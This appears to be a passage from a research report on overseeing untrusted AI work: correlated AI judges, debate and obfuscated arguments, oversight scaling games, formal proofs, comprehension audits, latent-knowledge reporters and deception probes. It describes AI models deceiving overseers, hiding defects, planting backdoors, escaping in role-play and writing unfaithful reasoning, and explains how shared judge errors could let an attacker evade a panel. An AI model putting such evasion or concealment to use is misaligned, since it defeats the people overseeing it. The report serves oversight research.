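Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in reviews of real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers. The AI reviewer running GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

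However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The three AI reviewers ran in the same software and could raise at most five points each, while editors often choose human reviewers for their different expertise. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses that the people didn't have, such as losing track of details across a long paper and its supplements. A company that already has one AI reviewer would probably learn more from adding a person than a second model. The reviewers read ordinary papers, so the study doesn't measure how well either group would recognize deliberate harm.

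### Why nine judges can be worth two

Overlap is only a moderate problem for critics, because a single correct criticism is enough if the auditor can confirm it. It is a much bigger problem when the auditor can't check the criticisms and lets several AI judges vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that all judges fail on the same questions.

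If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average vote is (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* times the variance of one vote. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times as large. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

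The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An auditor who treated a unanimous vote as nearly certain would seriously overestimate its reliability.

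Choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent. A panel with one judge per developer was worth 1.93 independent votes, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human answers were more varied, and groups of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes across three sets of questions.

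The questions were short, and some had no clear right answer, so a judge could reasonably disagree with the majority. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for another panel, whose ten judges were worth 3.51. In that panel too, changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. More votes of the same kind soon stop adding evidence, as do more studies that rest on one theory.

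Both studies measured unintentional mistakes. An attacker could do more damage by targeting the mistakes that all the judges share. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. A model that could predict which outputs fall into that 5% would get past the whole panel every time, and adding a tenth judge that makes the same mistakes wouldn't stop it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

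In a debate, one AI system defends an output, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Like an interactive proof, a debate is supposed to let the judge settle questions that would be too hard to answer alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes a single step that relies on a software library, saying that the version on the company's servers differs from the one in the documentation. The judge now only has to check which version is on the servers and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

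Debate helps the auditor only if the debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of an untrusted model might both avoid mentioning the harmful part of an action, and the judge would see them argue about something else.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps weaker AI judges spot wrong answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only a stronger model defending its own answer. In a debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. They also examined how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

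| Debating model | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without critic | Judge checked the answer, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
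| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense because an auditor who can't check a criticism can only judge which speaker sounds more believable.

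Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts. This suggests that one independent criticism may help an auditor nearly as much as a full debate, and it takes less work. But the debaters were not trying to deceive the judge, so the experiment shows only that critics can help with unintentional mistakes.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of deliberate concealment in which one AI agent tried to sell a used car to another for $12,600. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and might cost about $6,000 to replace, and it had been instructed to hide this. A small AI monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often still accepted bad deals because, although they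 had the information they needed, they couldn't turn it into a sensible counter-offer.

The monitor was much smaller than some of the sellers, so a weak helper can be useful against a stronger model. But the monitor could read the seller's reasoning, and an auditor can't count on that helping if a model learns to keep its plans out of what it writes.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

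Debate has a deeper problem that appears even when the critic is honest and as capable as its opponent. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the argument is wrong, but neither can feasibly show where.

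For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick mathematical test to show that the number isn't prime, but the judge doesn't understand the test. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater can find the factors, so the honest one doesn't know which claim to challenge. If only one range contains a factor, a random challenge has one chance in 1,000 of hitting it.

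The honest debater can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about any long and correct argument, so the judge learns nothing from the claim. *Debate update* left the problem unsolved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that a complete examination of the argument would give.

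Some misleading arguments can sway the judge even though the critic can refute them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a plausible claim may need a long rebuttal. A dishonest debater can keep making such claims until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

One reply is to require the defender to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, answering every reasonable criticism in advance. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may be far too long to write out in a form that people can check.

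Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another reply, which changes the rules of the debate:

1. A prover divides its main claim into smaller ones.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

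The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover has hidden an error so well that even the prover can't find it, then the prover can't reliably point to a wrong probability, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than its opponent.

An honest prover is only sure to win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the main claim. A long chain of reasoning can easily fail this condition. An argument that depends on 100 independent steps has about a 90% chance of being right if each step is 99.9% likely to be true, but only 37% if each is 99% likely. The rules would reject such an argument even if it were correct, because they don't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. They therefore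 reduce the risk of accepting harmful work but raise the false alarm rate. An honest prover can still win if it finds a different, stable argument.

The result is purely theoretical and assumes that people answer the simple questions at the end correctly. Finding out how many useful arguments are stable would require experiments with real models and human judges. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed. The current version is from July 2026.

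### As the capability gap grows

A company might avoid choosing between a weak helper and an untrusted one by increasing the helper's capability in small steps, with each generation of models assessing the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would work.

They measured capability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's chance of winning is

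1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had models play four games as overseers and as opponents, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role changed with general capability.

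| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden misbehaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates for all four games assume the company divides the gap into the best possible number of steps. They also depend on the fitted lines, because nobody ran a chain of models across a gap of 400 points.

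More steps don't always help, because every step has to succeed. In a game that favours neither side, an overseer has a 9% chance of bridging a 400-point gap in one step. If the gap is split into four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers an advantage worth 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps both succeed 58% of the time, and four steps all succeed 52% of the time. Small steps are useful only when overseeing is easier than attacking, and even then adding more steps can lower the chance of success.

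In these games, unlike in most of the studies of critics and judges, the researchers instructed models to deceive their overseers. In Backdoor Code, attackers' performance rose faster with model strength than overseers' did, because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Engels and colleagues say that the backdoors were often obvious to people, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of how a human expert with good tools would do.

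Several overseers together may be able to constrain an agent that a single overseer can't. Overman and Bayati (2026) report in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that a group of weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent in a coding test.

### Help that persuades without informing

An AI helper can also make an auditor's judgments worse. When a model defended its own answer, the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study became more likely to agree with that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models had no instructions to lie. A fluent explanation from an honest helper can therefore lower the recognition rate by making the work seem better than it is.

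In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of earlier models, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. The model didn't need a hidden aim for this to happen.

More recent models are also very good at changing people's minds on purpose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., preprint, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading somebody to donate is different from persuading a security expert that a program is safe, and an expert who can run the program can test what the helper says. But an auditor who can't follow the technical argument has little to go on besides how convincing the helper is. A company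 that chose its helpers by how satisfied auditors were with their explanations might therefore select for skill at persuasion.

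## Safeguards that do not depend on recognizing the harm

AI critics, judges and debates help people decide whether an output is harmful. A company can also adopt safeguards that don't require anyone to recognize the harm. It can accept only work that comes with a machine-checked proof, or only work that its own staff can explain. It can have the same work done twice, or examine the model instead of its output.

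### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step. In Lean, one such program, the author writes the claim and the whole argument as code. A small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The verdict depends only on the steps, so the author can be an untrusted model of any ability. If the kernel works correctly, it will not accept any proof of a false claim, and no human audit offers a comparable guarantee.

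This guarantee covers only the formal statement that was proved. Suppose a company wants a proof that a program never reveals a secret key. Somebody has to define "reveal" and describe the computer that runs the program. A correct proof from 2017 would probably have left out the fact that processors run some instructions before it is certain they are needed, and an attacker could still have exploited this with Spectre to extract the key.

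### The Navier-Stokes proof and its translation

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The company published a written proof and a Lean version. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and producing and checking the Lean version took another 17. In the proof, an outside force drives the fluid, which the official problem allows, so the proof doesn't settle what happens without one.

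*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean check had not confirmed the 166-page written proof. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean succeeds if the kernel accepts the result, and the accepted argument may differ from the written one.

In one example, a chatbot received a faulty proof of a true statement, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and was asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A reader who learned only that the Lean proof had passed the check might conclude that the written argument was sound.

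Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's written proof and the Lean version. One estimate in the written proof needs control over four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean estimate needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different form in Lean and is proved by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

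They also prove that faithful translation is in general even harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every text, but a person can still compare one lemma with its translation. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma with the four derivatives, and it pointed out the mismatch in under four minutes.

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem, for which it offers a million-dollar prize, had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Later that month, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s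 approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that by early November, Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

The theorem is therefore probably true, but the paper still needs ordinary review. An engineer who used the paper's four-derivative estimate would be relying on something Lean had never confirmed. A company that receives a machine-checked result from an untrusted model should be equally cautious about the accompanying explanation.

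### Checking the statement instead of the proof

People can sometimes check a formal statement quickly even when the proof is far too long to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He developed the proof with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof's theorem matched this statement. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof the next day.

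According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admitted that he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude worked out and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So there is now very strong evidence for a theorem whose proof nobody fully understands.

OpenAI announced another large proof on 26 October, concerning the mathematical foundations of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. About two weeks later, five outside physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that roughly a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

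A proof can also depend on material that outsiders don't have. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. They hadn't yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so outsiders couldn't fully check the result.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. But a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI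 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. In mid-October, the collection was still awaiting independent review, and the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

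Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only serious errors found in the first day, which OpenAI says its own audit found. The true error rate could be much higher. Translating the remaining proofs into Lean would help, but a successful translation might fix a mistake like the one in the polynomial example without anyone noticing, leaving the written paper wrong.

Machine-checking is easiest to apply in mathematics. Nobody knows how to write "this model is not scheming" as a formal statement, so a company that accepted only machine-checked work would have to do without most alignment research.

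### Accepting only work that people can explain

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself. An independent auditor picks an important component, experiment or change, and studies its code, results and history. The people responsible then attend a meeting, called at short notice, that lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

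At least one person must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the code's behaviour and the process that led to it, but good familiarity is enough for the main findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

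Auditors can discover that staff understanding is deteriorating by checking a random sample of contributions. If staff would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors notice every failure. If they noticed only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the first case.

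Bodkin and colleagues also measured how much attention human reviewers give to code in public AI projects. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026, using data from 224 organizations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

- The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024.
- Comments by human reviewers per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.
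- About 80% of the changes without detected AI use still got a human review. The rate was usually about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.
- For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

The fall in comments could mean that reviewers do about as much reviewing as before but have far more code to review, rather than that they became lazier. A reviewer who wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would write 35% as many per line, which is close to the observed fall for AI-assisted changes. Public projects may also differ from the companies' private work, and detectable AI use is only a minimum estimate of actual use.

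Comprehension audits would address this problem directly by giving people a reason to read what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. But no company has tried the audits yet, and the grading standards are untested.

The main objection is that people can understand a design thoroughly and still miss a flaw that depends on something they don't know. Before Spectre was disclosed in 2018, a good programmer could have explained every line of a vulnerable program and passed the audit. A storage engineer could explain a faster way to save files without knowing that it weakens the encryption. The auditor would have to know about the weakness to ask about it, and an auditor with similar training probably wouldn't know.

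Staff may also have learned their explanation from the model. If the model gave a coherent but incomplete account of why it made a change, staff can repeat that account accurately to the auditor. The audit is more useful if the auditor asks staff to predict what the system will do in a new situation and then runs the system to check, because a false explanation may lead to a wrong prediction.

This safeguard also excludes good work. Nobody can yet explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its author might fail a comprehension audit even though the theorem is better supported than almost anything else an AI system has produced. A company could exempt machine-checked proofs, but it would have to hold back an unexplained speed-up with no proof until somebody understood it or wrote a simpler version.

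### Doing the work twice

A company can have a second team or a different model build the same program from the same specification, without seeing the first version. If the first version contains a backdoor, the second probably won't, so a company that uses the second avoids the backdoor without knowing it existed. It can also run both versions and investigate whenever their answers differ.

Part of the xz backdoor was only in the packages that users downloaded. A Linux distributor that built its own package from the project's public code would have left that part out, and comparing the two packages would have exposed the difference.

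Repetition works best when the second attempt uses a different method. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a later, independent proof that reached the same bound by a different method. If the first proof had contained a subtle error, the second would have been unlikely to arrive at the same figure.

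Repeating a task doesn't remove a flaw that both attempts share. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The students hadn't copied one another, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard. Two AI models with similar training are likely to share even more flaws.

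The shared flaw can also be in the instructions. If the specification omits a check on who may read a file, both teams may build a program without it. Repeating an experiment also repeats any fault in the benchmark. A model that refuses 1,000 badly chosen questions will refuse them again when retested. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), several programs checked the Riemann proof, including some developed separately from Lean's main kernel. Using several programs guards against a bug in any one of them, but if the formal statement had been wrong, they would all have accepted a proof of the wrong statement.

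Repeating a task to check the result takes at least a second round of work, plus time to resolve disagreements, many of which will have innocent causes. When a model speeds up an existing program, the check takes less work because the slow version already exists. A company can run both versions on a sample of inputs and compare the results. Matching results are good evidence that the versions usually agree, but a random sample would almost certainly miss a difference that appears on only one input in 18 billion billion.

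### The diamond in the vault

A company could examine a model's internal representations of an output instead of the output itself. A model that plants a flaw on purpose presumably has some internal representation of the flaw. If people could read that representation, they wouldn't have to find the flaw themselves.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many machines that protect the diamond. The machines are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and its owners choose a series after which the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage.

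This works well against ordinary thieves. But a series of actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners would think the diamond was still in its place and approve. More cameras and sensors would help only until some series of actions fooled those too.

To predict the camera's view accurately, the AI system may have to keep track of where the diamond really is. If so, its internal numbers contain the information the owners need. ARC asks how to train a second program, called the reporter, to read those numbers and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

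Two very different reporters would both do perfectly under the obvious training method, which is to use cases where people know the answer. One would translate the information inside the system, while the other would work out and report what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Belief of a person watching the camera | Answer of a reporter that translates | Answer of a reporter that simulates the person |
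|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the third case, where the owners most need the truth. The owners would mistakenly label such cases "yes", so they can't supply the right answers for training. Training on their labels would reward the reporter that repeats their mistake.

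ARC considered many ways around this and looked for a case where each would fail. Better-informed people can label harder cases, but the reporter may then learn to simulate better-informed people. Developers can favour the simplest reporter, but if the AI system uses concepts very unlike ours, simulating a person may be simpler than translating. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but the report doesn't contain one. An ordinary training run might still happen to produce an honest translator, but the owners couldn't tell from its score.

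### Reading internal states and written reasoning

Experiments on real models have gone better than ARC's worst case. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive answers. A probe is a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. They tested the probes on a 70-billion-parameter language model in other situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

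The gap between *r* and *f* is much larger than most human reviewers achieve. If 100 of 100,000 outputs were deceptive and the same rates held, the probes would catch nearly all of them, and about one in 11 of the outputs they flagged would be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this performance too weak for a robust defence. They also knew which responses were deceptive, so the test doesn't show how a probe would perform in the third row of the table.

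*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ARC's reporter. The researchers trained a language model to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's internal numbers. The trained model could recover facts and harmful tendencies that the other model had learned in earlier training, even when they didn't appear in the input text. Here too, the researchers could check the answers because they knew what the other model had learned.

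Tools that do well on such tests don't always help in an investigation. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours that they didn't disclose when asked. Tools for reading internal states sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the models. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the investigator at all.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to understand than a model's internal numbers, and investigators relied on it after the attack on Hugging Face, but it is incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

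In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning therefore has to measure how much the reasoning reveals for each new model, and needs another safeguard ready in case it reveals too little.

### Harm that the model never thinks about

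Even a perfect reading of a model's thoughts would miss some harm. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) that a powerful AI might kill people without ever thinking about killing them. He compared this to a Hawaiian flower that died out because people were building nearby. The builders had no plan to destroy the flower, so an overseer reading their minds would have had to work out independently that the building would harm it.

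One reply is that people, unlike flowers, would resist. An AI system whose project threatened them would have to predict their objections and plan how to deal with them, and an overseer could detect those thoughts. This seems right for large, visible harms while people can still stop the system. It works less well for harm that people can't recognize, because they wouldn't resist it and the system would have no reason to plan for resistance.

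An overseer could also ask the system about side effects, which would make it consider them. But someone has to think of the right question, and the overseer still needs to know whether the system is reporting the truth or what a person would believe.

Wentworth's argument applies less to deliberate attacks. A model that introduces a flaw because it will do damage has to represent the damage in some way, so its internal states contain evidence of it. Reading those states is therefore more promising against sabotage than against unintentional mistakes, which the model doesn't represent as mistakes. Repeating the work independently is more likely to expose those mistakes.

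### Leaving the output unused

Some outputs will have no proof, no person who can explain them and no independent version to compare them with, and nobody will be able to interpret the model well enough to trust them. A company can still refuse to use such outputs. Its staff then only have to recognize what kind of output they have, which is much easier than recognizing whether it is harmful. The company can list the acceptable kinds before a tempting result arrives.

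The rule would hinder work in mathematics only a little and work in software perhaps moderately, since people could often ask for a simpler version of the software. It would most hinder conceptual research, including theories of how to align systems more capable than people. Companies hope that AI will help most with these questions because human researchers have made slow progress on them. A company that follows the rule may fall behind one that doesn't, so it will be under pressure to make exceptions.

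An AI developer could recover some of the value of an untrusted output by using it only as a suggestion. If a model proposes a new way to detect scheming, researchers can ignore the model's evidence, design their own experiment and see whether the method works. They would still depend on the model to choose the idea, but not to show that it is right. This takes longer and only works for ideas that people can test.

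The safety assessment of the next model is probably the hardest output to discard. If AI agents did most of the assessment and nobody can check their work, a company that discards it has to either delay the model until people can do their own assessment or release the model with less evidence than the company seemed to have.
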